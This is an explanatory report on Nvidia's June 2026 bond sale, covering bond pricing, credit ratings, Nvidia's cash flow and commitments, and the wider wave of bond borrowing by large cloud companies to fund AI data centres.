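# Nvidia's $25 billion bond sale of June 2026

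## How corporate bonds work, and what Nvidia owed before 2026

On 15 June 2026 Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips behind AI, borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds in seven series, each with its own maturity and interest rate. It was the company's first bond sale in five years, and according to Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale*, it surprised investors because Nvidia had told them little beforehand. The sale also drew attention as part of a larger rush to borrow for AI, which Smith and Freitas (2026) describe in *Nvidia Joins AI Borrowing Frenzy with $25 Billion Bond Sale*.

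### Coupon, price, yield and spread

A bond is a loan that the borrower splits into small identical pieces and sells to many lenders. Whoever holds a piece collects interest on fixed dates and gets the face value back on a set day, called the maturity date. A lender who wants the money back sooner has to sell the piece to another investor, at whatever price that investor will pay.

The longest of Nvidia's June bonds matures on 15 June 2056, and Nvidia sold $3.5 billion of it. Its coupon, the fixed yearly interest as a percentage of face value, is 5.625%, according to NVIDIA's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026). An investor with $1,000 of face value receives $56.25 a year, half each June and half each December, and then $1,000 at maturity.

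Buyers paid slightly less than $1,000 for this. The price was 99.957% of face value, or $999.57. The missing 43 cents are a small extra gain, which is why the yield, the yearly return to a buyer who pays today's price and holds the bond to maturity, is a touch higher than the coupon, at 5.628%. Formally, the yield is the rate *y* at which all the promised payments, each discounted for the time until it arrives, add up to the price:

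999.57 = 28.125/(1 + y/2) + 28.125/(1 + y/2)² + … + (28.125 + 1,000)/(1 + y/2)⁶⁰

The sum has sixty terms because the bond runs for thirty years and pays twice a year. (It ignores three days at the start, since interest only runs from 18 June.)

A bond's coupon is fixed, so its price falls when market interest rates rise and rises when they fall. If investors wanted 6.628% for this thirty-year bond soon after the sale, one percentage point more, the same calculation would give a price of about $870. Anyone who sold at that price would lose 13%, even if Nvidia had never missed a payment. The same rise in rates would lower the price of Nvidia's new two-year bond by only about 2%, because its holder gets the full face value back within two years.

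The US government borrows in the same way, through Treasury bonds, which investors treat as nearly free of default risk. Banks price a company's bond against a benchmark, a Treasury bond of similar maturity. The benchmark for Nvidia's 2056 bond was a Treasury bond due in February 2056, which yielded 4.978% on the day. Nvidia paid 65 basis points (0.65 percentage points) more, for a yield of 5.628%.

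Those 65 basis points are the spread, the extra interest lenders receive for the risk that Nvidia defaults and for holding something harder to sell than a Treasury bond. On $3.5 billion, the spread comes to about $23 million a year, out of roughly $197 million in interest. The rest, nearly nine-tenths, is the going rate for borrowing dollars for thirty years, which has little to do with Nvidia.

Banks set the spread through something like an auction. The banks running a sale announce a rough spread, collect investors' bids in an order book, and cut the spread if the bids are plentiful. They cut the spread on the 2056 bond by 25 basis points, to 65, according to AskFuzz's *Nvidia launches first corporate bond offering in 5 years*, a summary of Reuters' reporting that put orders for all seven series at about $85 billion. Such totals probably overstate how much investors want to own, because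 a fund that expects to receive only a fraction of its bid has a reason to bid for more than it wants.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies, chiefly S&P and Moody's, give investors an opinion on how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower pays for the rating. S&P Global Ratings acknowledges that this creates potential conflicts of interest, which it tries to limit by separating its sales staff from its analysts.

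S&P Global Ratings (2025) uses a scale from AAA down to D, for default, with a plus or minus for finer steps. Moody's uses a scale from Aaa to C and adds a 1, 2 or 3, where 1 is the best. The table follows the usual pairing of the two scales, which is also used by the Basel Committee, the international body that sets rules for banks, and by an O'Reilly textbook. The match is only approximate at the bottom. The last column shows Nvidia's ratings at each of its bond sales since 2016.

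| S&P | Moody's | Nvidia's rating at its bond sales |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | |
| AA+ | Aa1 | Moody's, June 2026 |
| AA | Aa2 | S&P, June 2026 |
| AA- | Aa3 | |
| A+ | A1 | |
| A | A2 | Moody's, June 2021 |
| A- | A3 | S&P, March 2020 and June 2021; Moody's, March 2020 |
| BBB+ | Baa1 | Moody's, September 2016 |
| BBB | Baa2 | |
| BBB- (lowest investment grade) | Baa3 (lowest investment grade) | S&P, September 2016 |
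| BB+ to BB- | Ba1 to Ba3 | |
| B+ to B- | B1 to B3 | |
| CCC+ to CCC- | Caa1 to Caa3 | |
| CC, C, D | Ca, C | |

The most important cutoff for investors is BBB- or Baa3. Bonds with that rating or higher are investment grade, and many funds and insurers hold little or nothing rated lower. In S&P's historical statistics, 0.91% of companies rated BBB defaulted within three years, compared with 4.17% of those rated BB and 12.41% of those rated B.

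Nvidia was far above that border in June 2026, though the two agencies' ratings were one step apart. S&P rated it AA, the third-highest step on its scale. Moody's rated it Aa1, the second-highest step on its scale and equivalent to AA+ at S&P. The gap is small, since by S&P's definition even the whole AA category differs from AAA "only to a small degree".

Both ratings were fairly new. S&P had raised Nvidia from AA- because of demand for AI, as Asianet Newsable's *AI boom to drive NVDA higher* reported. Akros' *Catalyst Event* (2026), an entry in an index provider's log, dates the upgrade to 11 June, four days before the bond sale. Moody's had raised its rating from Aa3 to Aa2 in March 2025, according to Investing.com's *Moody's lifts NVIDIA stock rating to Aa2, maintains positive outlook* (2025). It raised the rating again, to Aa1, some time between then and the sale.

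Agencies also publish an outlook, which indicates how a rating may change. For investment-grade borrowers, S&P's outlook generally covers up to two years. In June 2026 S&P's outlook for Nvidia was stable and Moody's was positive, meaning that Moody's might raise its rating to the top of its scale. S&P issues a separate notice, CreditWatch, when an event or sudden change calls for a fresh look at a rating. CreditWatch negative means that S&P may soon lower the rating.

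### Credit default swaps

A rating can stay the same for years, but the price of a credit default swap (CDS), which reflects the same risk, can change every day. A CDS is a contract that works like insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly price, in basis points of the amount insured, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults.

At a hypothetical price of 50 basis points, which is not Nvidia's, insuring $10 million of a company's debt costs $50,000 a year. If the company defaults and its bonds then trade at 40% of face value, the seller of the insurance pays the other 60%, or $6 million. Dividing the price by the percentage lost gives a rough yearly chance of default of 0.50% ÷ 0.60, or about 0.8%. This estimate is usually too high because the price also includes compensation to the seller for taking the risk.

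The buyer doesn't have to own any of the company's bonds. A bank that would lose money some other way if the company failed can buy the swap, and so can a fund that wants to bet against a whole industry. Heavy buying by such buyers can raise the price even when the company's ability to pay hasn't changed, so a CDS price reacts quickly but is harder to interpret than a rating.

### The bond sales of 2016, 2020 and 2021

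Ten years before the $25 billion sale, Nvidia was a much less trusted borrower. In September 2016 it sold $2 billion of bonds, half with a 2.20% coupon due in 2021 and half with a 3.20% coupon due in 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Current Report* (2016), the company wanted to set money aside to repay its convertible notes due in 2018, which are bonds that holders can exchange for shares or their value, and to have some for general uses such as dividends or share buybacks. S&P then rated Nvidia BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and NVIDIA's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2016) shows spreads of 100 and 150 basis points.

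The next sale came on 26 March 2020, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, and for much longer terms. Nvidia raised $5 billion: $1.5 billion at 2.85% due in 2030, $1 billion at 3.50% due in 2040, $2 billion at 3.50% due in 2050 and $500 million at 3.70% due in 2060. The stated purpose was "general corporate purposes", possibly including repayment of debt, a phrase that ties the company to almost nothing. (A fee table in NVIDIA's *Prospectus Supplement* (2020) has 3.700% for the 2050 notes. That is a misprint, and the cover has the right figure.)

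Lenders were nervous that month. Nvidia's ratings were better than in 2016, yet NVIDIA's *Transaction Overview* (2020) lists spreads of 205 to 225 basis points. Nvidia paid a spread of 205 basis points on the thirty-year bond, more than three times the 65 it paid in June 2026. The 2020 bond still cost the company far less, yielding 3.514% against 5.628% in 2026, because the Treasury benchmark yielded only 1.464% at the time.

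Nvidia's last bond sale before 2026 was in June 2021. NVIDIA's *Current Report* (2021) dates the company's agreement with its banks to 14 June and the bonds to 16 June. The company again raised $5 billion for general corporate purposes, in four parts of $1.25 billion each, with coupons of 0.309% (due in 2023), 0.584% (2024), 1.55% (2028) and 2.00% (2031). NVIDIA's *Transaction Overview* (2021) lists spreads of just 15 to 55 basis points.

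Each of the four sales from 2016 to 2026 included a ten-year bond, so the terms are easy to compare:

| Sale | Treasury benchmark yield | Spread (basis points) | Yield on Nvidia's ten-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 1.724% | 150 | 3.224% |
| March 2020 | 0.843% | 205 | 2.893% |
| June 2021 | 1.499% | 55 | 2.049% |
| June 2026 | 4.473% | 50 | 4.973% |

Nvidia's spreads have not closely followed its credit ratings. Between March 2020 and June 2021 the spread fell by 150 basis points, mostly because market sentiment had improved. S&P's rating stayed at A- over that period, and Moody's rose by one step. Between 2021 and 2026 each agency raised Nvidia by four steps, but the ten-year spread fell by only 5 basis points and the two-year spread rose from 15 to 20. One possible reason is that Nvidia sold five times as much debt in 2026 as in 2021. Another is that a spread of 15 or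 20 basis points has little room to fall.

### What Nvidia still owed in April 2026

The notes due in 2021, 2023 and 2024 had matured by the spring of 2026, which took $3.5 billion off the $12 billion that Nvidia had raised in those three earlier sales. In its accounts for 26 April 2026, seven weeks before the new sale, NVIDIA (2026) listed the remaining $8.5 billion in seven issues:

| Coupon | Amount | Maturity date | Year of sale |
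|---|---|---|---|
| 3.20% | $1.0 billion | 16 September 2026 | 2016 |
| 1.55% | $1.25 billion | 15 June 2028 | 2021 |
| 2.85% | $1.5 billion | 1 April 2030 | 2020 |
| 2.00% | $1.25 billion | 15 June 2031 | 2021 |
| 3.50% | $1.0 billion | 1 April 2040 | 2020 |
| 3.50% | $2.0 billion | 1 April 2050 | 2020 |
| 3.70% | $0.5 billion | 1 April 2060 | 2020 |

The balance sheet has a slightly lower figure, $8.47 billion, because accountants spread the small discounts and selling costs over the life of each bond. Nvidia could also borrow up to $25 billion for short periods through a commercial paper programme, but it had not used any of this.

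The interest on this debt was small relative to Nvidia's profit. The coupons on all seven issues add up to about $243 million a year, an average rate of just under 2.9%. Nvidia's operating profit in the quarter to 26 April was $53.5 billion, and at that rate it earned enough to cover a year's coupons in about ten hours.

The debt also carried low interest rates by the standards of 2026. Nvidia estimated that its $8.5 billion of bonds was worth $7.4 billion, 13% less than face value, even though S&P and Moody's both rated the company more highly than when it sold them. The bonds had lost value because interest rates had risen, and an investor who could get well over 4% on new bonds would not pay full price for an old one with a 2% coupon.

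This gave Nvidia a reason to leave most of its old bonds alone. Under its contracts, Nvidia could repay them early, but never for less than face value, so it would have been replacing money borrowed at 2% or 3% with money borrowed at 4% or 5%. The exception was the $1 billion due in September 2026, which Nvidia had to repay soon anyway and could repay without a penalty from 16 June, the day after the new sale. The stated purpose of the $25 billion included "repayment and refinancing of outstanding notes", but only that $1 billion fell due before June 2028.

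Nvidia's existing bondholders could not stop it from borrowing more. Their contracts restrict the company, with exceptions, from pledging its assets to other lenders, selling property and leasing it back, and merging with another company. If someone took Nvidia over and both rating agencies then cut the bonds below investment grade, holders could demand repayment at 101% of face value. But the contracts do not cap Nvidia's debt, as the company told investors in 2020, and do not require it to keep its profits or cash above any set level. Nvidia could therefore increase its bonds from $8.5 billion to $33.5 billion in a single day without the existing holders' consent.

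## Nvidia's cash and commitments in spring 2026

In the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, Nvidia had $48.6 billion left over after running and equipping its business, yet its reserves of cash and debt securities grew by only $0.7 billion. Nvidia published these results for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, the year ending in January 2027, on 20 May. They were the latest accounts investors had when they bid for the new bonds on 15 June.

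### Profit and cash flow in the April quarter

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports revenue of $81.6 billion, 85% more than a year earlier, including $75.2 billion from data centres. About 25 cents of each dollar of sales went on making the products and 9 cents on research and other running costs, leaving an operating profit of $53.5 billion.

Although net profit is measured after tax, it was even higher, at $58.3 billion, because Nvidia had a $15.9 billion gain on its holdings in other companies. Nearly all of that gain was unrealised, meaning the holdings had risen in value but Nvidia hadn't sold them. Excluding such gains and a few smaller items, Nvidia put its net profit at $45.5 billion. This figure is more useful to a lender, since Nvidia can't pay interest with an unrealised gain.

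Nvidia's business brought in $50.3 billion of cash. The company spent only $1.8 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets such as patents, because other companies manufacture its chips. That left free cash flow of $48.6 billion.

Timing raised that figure in two ways. Nvidia made no federal income tax payments in the April quarter and had two to make in the next one, so its taxes due within a year rose from $2.7 billion to $10.6 billion in three months. Some customers also paid before their invoices were due. Multiplying the quarter's figure by four, to get $194 billion a year, would therefore overstate what Nvidia was earning at the time.

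Nvidia spent nearly all its free cash flow on equity investments and its own shares. It paid $18.6 billion for stakes in private companies and infrastructure funds, more than in the whole of the previous financial year. It put another $8.0 billion into publicly traded securities. Almost all of these must have been shares, because its holdings of debt securities fell by about the amount that matured. It spent $19.3 billion buying back its own shares and paid $2.1 billion in taxes on employees' share awards. It also paid $243 million in dividends, at one cent a share.

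Nvidia had enough cash to pay its bills. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars* cited the free cash flow, rounded to $49 billion, and judged that the company did not look short of cash. But Nvidia defines free cash flow as the amount before share purchases, which were its largest use of money.

Three direct customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, and three owed it 64% of the $40.7 billion that customers had yet to pay. Nvidia warned in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) that customers with less capital might struggle to finance large data centres, which could reduce its sales.

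### Why reports gave two figures for Nvidia's cash

Reports put Nvidia's cash at either about $13.2 billion or about $50.3 billion. Both numbers are correct, and they differ in what they count.

The $13.2 billion is cash and cash equivalents. Cash equivalents are safe investments, usually maturing within three months of purchase, that accountants treat as cash. Nvidia had $10.2 billion of its total in money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw at short notice.

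The $50.3 billion includes $37.1 billion of marketable debt securities, which are bonds and similar loans that Nvidia can sell on any working day. Of these, $21.4 billion were US Treasury securities, $13.6 billion were debts of highly rated companies, and most of the rest were debts of US government agencies. Nvidia would have received much of this money soon without selling anything, because $24.3 billion of its debt securities, including some it counted as cash equivalents, matured within a year. The $50.3 billion is the better figure for judging whether Nvidia could pay its bills.

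Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a third figure, $62.6 billion, for 25 January 2026. It includes $12.9 billion of listed shares, which Nvidia removed from its headline total in the April accounts. Without those shares, the total was $49.7 billion in January and $50.3 billion in April. The apparent fall from $62.6 billion to $50.3 billion comes from the change in definition.

Nvidia held $39.1 billion of listed shares in other companies in April, including some warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) and convertible preferred shares. The balance sheet lists $30.2 billion of this under current assets and $8.9 billion under "other assets". One holding was in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and is a large customer of Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) reported that Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares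 in January at $87.20 each, a kind of deal that critics call circular financing.

Nvidia couldn't have raised much money quickly by selling these shares. Agreements not to sell, called lock-ups, covered $8.9 billion of them until as late as December 2027, and shorter lock-ups covered $27.4 billion. If the two amounts don't overlap, as seems likely, only about $2.8 billion of the shares were free to sell. The value of the whole holding could also change quickly, and Nvidia calculated that a 10% fall in prices would cost it $3.9 billion.

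Nvidia's stakes in private companies and funds, worth another $43.4 billion on the balance sheet, were even harder to sell. Its listed and private holdings totaled $82.5 billion, about double the $40.0 billion of three months earlier and almost a third of its total assets.

### What Nvidia had already promised

Nvidia had also committed to large payments that do not appear as debt. The largest were supply commitments, which are obligations to pay suppliers for future parts and manufacturing capacity. The table lists the main items as of 26 April.

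| Commitment | Amount | When it falls due | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply commitments | $119 billion | $95 billion by January 2027, the rest in fiscal 2028 to 2031 | Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders |
| Leases not yet begun, mostly for data centres | $32.4 billion | Leases start between mid-2026 and fiscal 2033 and last 3 to 20 years | Nvidia expects to begin them |
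| Cloud services | $30 billion | $6 billion by January 2027, then $2 billion to $7 billion a year | Nvidia may reduce or end the service |
| Investments in other companies and funds | $27 billion | By January 2027 | Subject to conditions |
| Other suppliers | $6 billion | Mostly by January 2027 | No stated right to cancel |
| Leases already running | $5.6 billion | $0.5 billion by January 2027, more than half after January 2031 | Firm |
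| Remaining payment for a Groq licence | $4.0 billion | Within a year | Firm, and already on the balance sheet |
| Guarantees of partners' leases | Up to $3.5 billion | Only if a partner defaults | Firm, but shrinks over 5 to 7 years |

Nvidia had about $128 billion of supply, cloud, investment and current lease payments due in the nine months to January 2027, roughly two and a half times its cash and debt securities. About three-quarters of that was for parts and manufacturing, which Nvidia would normally pay for from sales of the finished products. In the April quarter, its revenue was about four times its production costs.

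The danger was that Nvidia would order too much. The $95 billion of supply payments due by January averages almost $32 billion a quarter, while Nvidia's production costs in the April quarter were $20.5 billion. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Nvidia pays for many parts well before it sells the product, but the company was clearly preparing for much higher sales. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote that it had secured enough inventory and capacity to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters".

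Nvidia had lost money on such orders before. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Demand for the chip collapsed, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer needed. A year later its total supply commitments were $119 billion, 26 times that charge. Nvidia did not publish how much of this it could still cancel, so outsiders couldn't work out what a sudden drop in demand would cost.

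The commitments were also growing fast. In January, supply commitments had been $95.2 billion and cloud commitments $27 billion. Pledged investments had more than doubled since then, from $11.4 billion to $27 billion. The cloud services and most of the new leases were for Nvidia's own research and development. The investments were in its customers and partners, including some AI model developers that may use Nvidia's chips through cloud services. In the annual report, Nvidia had said that it was finalising an investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but that the deal might not go ahead.

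The remaining payment to Groq, another AI chip company, was for a non-exclusive licence. Nvidia had paid $13 billion towards it in the previous financial year. The guarantees covered the rent that some of Nvidia's partners owed on their facilities, and Nvidia received warrants in return. The partners had set aside $712 million to reduce what Nvidia would lose if they failed to pay.

Nvidia's share buyback plans were larger but much less binding. On 26 April, Nvidia still had permission from its board to buy back $38.5 billion of shares. On 18 May, the board added $80 billion, for a total of $118.5 billion minus whatever Nvidia had spent on buybacks since 26 April. The permission has no end date, and Nvidia can suspend its purchases at any time.

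The board also raised the quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share. With 24.2 billion shares outstanding, the dividend would cost about $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year. Nvidia scheduled the first payment at the new rate for 26 June, 11 days after the bond sale. The board could change later dividends, but companies rarely cut a dividend soon after raising it because investors tend to see a cut as a sign of trouble.

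### The unused commercial paper programme

Nvidia could also borrow by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that is usually repaid within nine months. A company that wants the money for longer sells new paper to repay the old. In January 2026 Nvidia enlarged its commercial paper programme from $575 million to $25 billion. It told shareholders that it would keep considering commercial paper in managing its cash.

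Nvidia had not used its commercial paper programme as of 26 April. The programme did not guarantee it $25 billion, because investors would have to be willing to buy the paper on the day Nvidia offered it. A company with Nvidia's ratings would rarely have trouble finding buyers, except perhaps in a market panic. Commercial paper could easily have covered a gap of a few months, such as the one left by two tax payments in a single quarter. It is poorly suited to a thirty-year need, because Nvidia would have to find new lenders several times a year and accept whatever rate they asked at the time.

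### A year of cash coming in and going out

A full year gives a fairer picture than the April quarter because it includes tax payments that fell outside the quarter. The table covers the twelve months to 26 April 2026. Its figures are the cash flows for the financial year that ended in January, plus those for the April 2026 quarter, minus those for the April 2025 quarter. Payments to suppliers, cloud companies and landlords are already deducted in the first line.

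| Twelve months to 26 April 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | +125.6 |
| Property, equipment and intangible assets | −6.7 |
| Free cash flow (rounded separately) | 119.0 |
| Buybacks of Nvidia's own shares | −45.3 |
| Stakes in private companies and funds | −35.3 |
| Listed shares and other securities, less sales and repayments | −17.3 |
| Groq licence | −13.0 |
| Taxes on employees' share awards, less money from employee share plans | −7.8 |
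| Acquisitions and other items | −1.3 |
| Dividends | −1.0 |
| Change in cash and cash equivalents | −2.0 |

Nvidia spent slightly more than its free cash flow over the year and borrowed nothing. Its wider reserve, including debt securities, fell from $52.4 billion to $50.3 billion. Most of the spending was voluntary, and the buybacks totaled nearly twice the $25 billion that Nvidia raised in June.

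If free cash flow had stayed at $119 billion for another year, about $56 billion of it would have gone to the larger dividend, the $27 billion of pledged investments, the remaining Groq payment and the $1 billion bond due in September. Another $8 billion would have gone to employees' share awards. That would have left Nvidia about $55 billion, enough to repeat the past year's buybacks with roughly $10 billion left over. It would have fallen short, by about $16 billion, only if it had also matched the past year's $53 billion of spending on stakes in other companies rather than the $27 billion it had pledged.

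Even that $16 billion shortfall is calculated assuming no growth, whereas free cash flow in the April quarter was 86% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia expected revenue of about $91 billion in the July quarter, and Nvidia (2026) later reported $96.2 billion. On these numbers, it could have met its obligations without the bond money by covering the shortfall from its reserves. Borrowing let it keep buying its own and other companies' shares without drawing down those reserves.

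## Borrowing by the large cloud companies before June 2026

Unlike Nvidia, the large cloud companies spend heavily on buildings and equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook) build most of the largest AI data centres, and by June 2026 analysts expected them to spend about as much cash on construction that year as their businesses brought in. For years they had paid for expansion with cash from their businesses, as Reuters (2026) noted when Meta sold bonds in April. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all sold bonds in amounts that companies had previously raised mostly to pay for takeovers.

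The four large cloud companies had sold bonds before, but not often. Amazon's last sale in the US market had been in November 2022. According to the fund manager Vanguard, the four companies and Oracle sold about 2% of new US investment-grade bonds in 2023 and 2024, 6% in 2025 and 11% in 2026.

### Where Meta's cash went

The table uses Meta's accounts to illustrate the change. It starts with the cash Meta's business brought in and subtracts capital spending (buildings, servers and other equipment), then payments to shareholders. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the annual results Meta (2026) published in January.

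| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 91.3 | 115.8 | 32.2 |
| Capital spending | −39.2 | −72.2 | −19.8 |
| Free cash flow | 52.1 | 43.6 | 12.4 |
| Share repurchases | −30.1 | −26.3 | 0 |
| Dividends | −5.1 | −5.3 | −1.3 |
| Left over (rounded separately) | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Meta's business brought in $24 billion more cash in 2025 than in 2024, but its capital spending rose by $33 billion. After capital spending and payments to shareholders, it had $12 billion left. It also paid $18.4 billion in taxes on employees' share awards, $18.3 billion for stakes in private companies and $4.2 billion for acquisitions, which left a gap of about $29 billion. A $30 billion bond sale covered the gap by bringing in $29.9 billion.

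Meta could have managed without the bonds. Its cash and marketable securities rose from $77.8 billion to $81.6 billion over the year; without the bonds, they would have fallen by a third, to about $52 billion. The borrowing doubled Meta's long-term debt, from $28.8 billion to $58.7 billion.

Meta had less cash to spare in 2026. It bought back no shares in the last quarter of 2025 or the first quarter of 2026, and on 29 April Meta (2026) raised its forecast of the year's capital spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion. At the first quarter's pace, its operations would bring in $129 billion over the year. Capital spending at the middle of the forecast, $135 billion, would use up all of that, and dividends and taxes on share awards would bring the shortfall to about $29 billion. Cash from operations was 34% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, and if it kept growing at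 that rate all year, the shortfall would be only about $3 billion. Meta sold another $25 billion of bonds on 30 April.

### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Large technology companies spent around $400 billion in 2025 and were on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25b in first corporate bond sale in five years* (2026). These totals cover all the companies' capital spending, most of which was on AI, though Reuters describes all of it as AI spending.

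Spending forecasts for 2026 kept rising, though they didn't all cover the same companies. In January, Moody's expected six companies to spend $500 billion, according to The Star's *Alphabet's debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (2026). By March, the forecasts of the four large cloud companies and Oracle totaled about $650 billion, according to Treasury & Risk's *Amazon issuing nearly $50 billion in bonds* (2026). For comparison, the same article reported that 21 other companies, including Exxon Mobil, Walmart and the largest US-based carmakers, expected to spend a combined $180 billion.

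In May, Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026) put planned spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at "as much as" $725 billion. Swissinfo also gave a figure of about $725 billion that month, but included Oracle. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion, Alphabet up to $190 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The remaining $190 billion would be Microsoft's alone under the first report, and Microsoft's and Oracle's combined under the second.

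Goldman Sachs gave the highest figure for 2026 on 12 June, three days before Nvidia's sale. It put the year's spending at $770 billion, based on the average of analysts' forecasts rather than the companies' own plans. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) quoted the bank's estimate that this equalled 100% of the companies' cash from operations. On that estimate, the companies would have to fund dividends, share repurchases and acquisitions from reserves, new debt or new shares.

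Morgan Stanley expected about $3 trillion of spending on data centres and similar infrastructure between November 2025 and the end of 2028, or a little under $1 trillion a year. It thought cash flow could pay for about half, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet sells $25 billion in corporate bonds* (2025).

### The main dollar bond sales

Meta began this run of bond sales on 30 October 2025, the day after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that spending would rise further. Its shares fell by as much as 14% that day, yet investors placed record orders for its bonds, as Treasury & Risk's *Meta defies AI spending gloom with bond sale* (2025) reported. The two reactions are compatible because shareholders lose if Meta's new data centres earn too little, while bondholders only need Meta to remain able to pay them.

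The table lists the main dollar bond sales up to 14 June 2026. The order figures are the highest totals reported, and most come from unnamed people who spoke to news agencies.

| Date | Company | Amount | Longest maturity | Spread on longest bond (basis points) | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion | 40 years | 110 | $125 billion |
| 3 November 2025 | Alphabet | $17.5 billion | 50 years | 107 | $90 billion |
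| 17 November 2025 | Amazon | $15 billion | 40 years | 85 | $80 billion |
| 9 February 2026 | Alphabet | $20 billion | 40 years | 95 | $103 billion |
| 10 March 2026 | Amazon | $37 billion | 50 years | 130 | $126 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | Meta | $25 billion | 40 years | – | $96 billion |

Investors withdrew about half their orders for Amazon's November bond sale as its banks cut the spreads on offer, people involved told the credit news service 9fin. That would have left roughly $40 billion of bids for $15 billion of bonds. The banks first offered the 40-year bond at a spread of 115 basis points and then cut it to 85, according to Hall (2025), in *Amazon secures $15 billion through six-part corporate bond sale*.

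Amazon's March sale took place while the US was at war with Iran. The US market for new bonds had closed completely the day before, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever*. Amazon had planned to raise $25 billion to $30 billion in dollars and raised $37 billion. A sale in euros the same week brought the total to about $54 billion, beating the $49 billion record set by the telephone company Verizon in 2013.

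By the end of April, investors were becoming choosier. Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported higher spreads than in October on nearly all six series of Meta's new bonds. Orders were $29 billion lower than in October, although the sale was also smaller. Bids still came to 3.8 times the amount on offer, down from 4.2 times in October.

Microsoft was the exception. The fund manager TwentyFour Asset Management, in TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*, called it the only company in the group that had not yet raised long-term debt for its 2026–27 capital spending. ("Hyperscaler" is the usual press term for the large cloud companies, often with Oracle included.)

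### Bonds in other currencies

Alphabet and Amazon also borrowed heavily outside the dollar market. The dollar values below are approximate.

| Date | Company | Amount | In dollars | Longest maturity or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Alphabet | €6.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 39 years |
| 10 February 2026 | Alphabet | £5.5 billion and 3.055 billion Swiss francs | $12 billion | 100 years, in sterling |
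| March 2026 | Amazon | €14.5 billion | $17 billion | 38 years |
| 5 May 2026 | Alphabet | €9 billion and C$8.5 billion | $17 billion | Alphabet's largest euro sale |
| 12 May 2026 | Amazon | 2.82 billion Swiss francs | $3.6 billion | 25 years |
| 15 May 2026 | Alphabet | ¥576.5 billion | $3.6 billion | 40 years |
| 8 June 2026 | Amazon | C$14 billion | $10 billion | 30 years |

The yen bonds were Alphabet's first. According to Reuters' *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion* (2026), they were also the largest yen bond sale by any foreign company, exceeding the ¥430 billion that Berkshire Hathaway raised in 2019. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural ¥576.5 Billion Offering* (2026), a notice from Alphabet's law firm, lists seven series, with coupons from 1.965% on the three-year bonds to 4.599% on the forty-year bonds.

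Those coupons are lower than dollar rates, but a company that needs dollars has to convert the yen and bear the risk that the yen rises before it repays. Hedging that risk generally costs about as much as the lower interest rate saves. Amazon's Swiss franc bonds also carried clearly higher spreads than its dollar bonds, and spreads close to those on its euro bonds, a Swiss portfolio manager said in Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI*.

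The companies gained new lenders. A fund that already holds a lot of Alphabet's dollar bonds may have reached its limit for one borrower, while an insurer in Tokyo or Zurich may own none. US investors were showing signs of fatigue, while Japanese investors remained "yield-hungry", in the words of Taketoshi Tsuchiya, president of Fujiwara Capital, quoted by The Edge Singapore.

By June 2026, Amazon had borrowed more than $82 billion since the start of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record*. Alphabet had sold nearly $60 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-May, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026).

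*Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (Mealha, 2026) must have the wrong period for Alphabet's borrowing. It reports that the company raised more than $85 billion of debt in six currencies in the first quarter of 2026 alone, but Alphabet didn't sell Canadian dollar or yen bonds until May. The amount matches Bloomberg's $60 billion plus the $25 billion that Alphabet raised in November 2025.

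### Separate companies, private loans and new shares

A cloud company can also get a data centre without borrowing in its own name. A separate company, usually owned at least partly by outside investors, borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to the cloud company. The lenders rely on the rent for repayment. If the cloud company doesn't control the separate company, accounting rules generally keep the loan off its balance sheet, though it still has to pay the rent.

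Meta used such an arrangement for a data centre in Louisiana. The project raised $27 billion through a private bond sale shortly before Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds. Meta's reported long-term debt rose by $29.9 billion in 2025, all of which came from its own bonds. The reported debt therefore excludes the Louisiana borrowing, which was nearly half of the $57 billion that lenders provided for Meta and the project within a few weeks.

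The cloud companies can also borrow from private credit funds, which collect money from insurers, pension funds and other investors and lend it directly. JPMorgan suggested in November 2025 that Amazon could use these funds to raise money against its existing data centres, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*. Amazon could put the buildings into a joint venture, or sell them and rent them back. It would get cash at once in exchange for years of rent, much like a loan.

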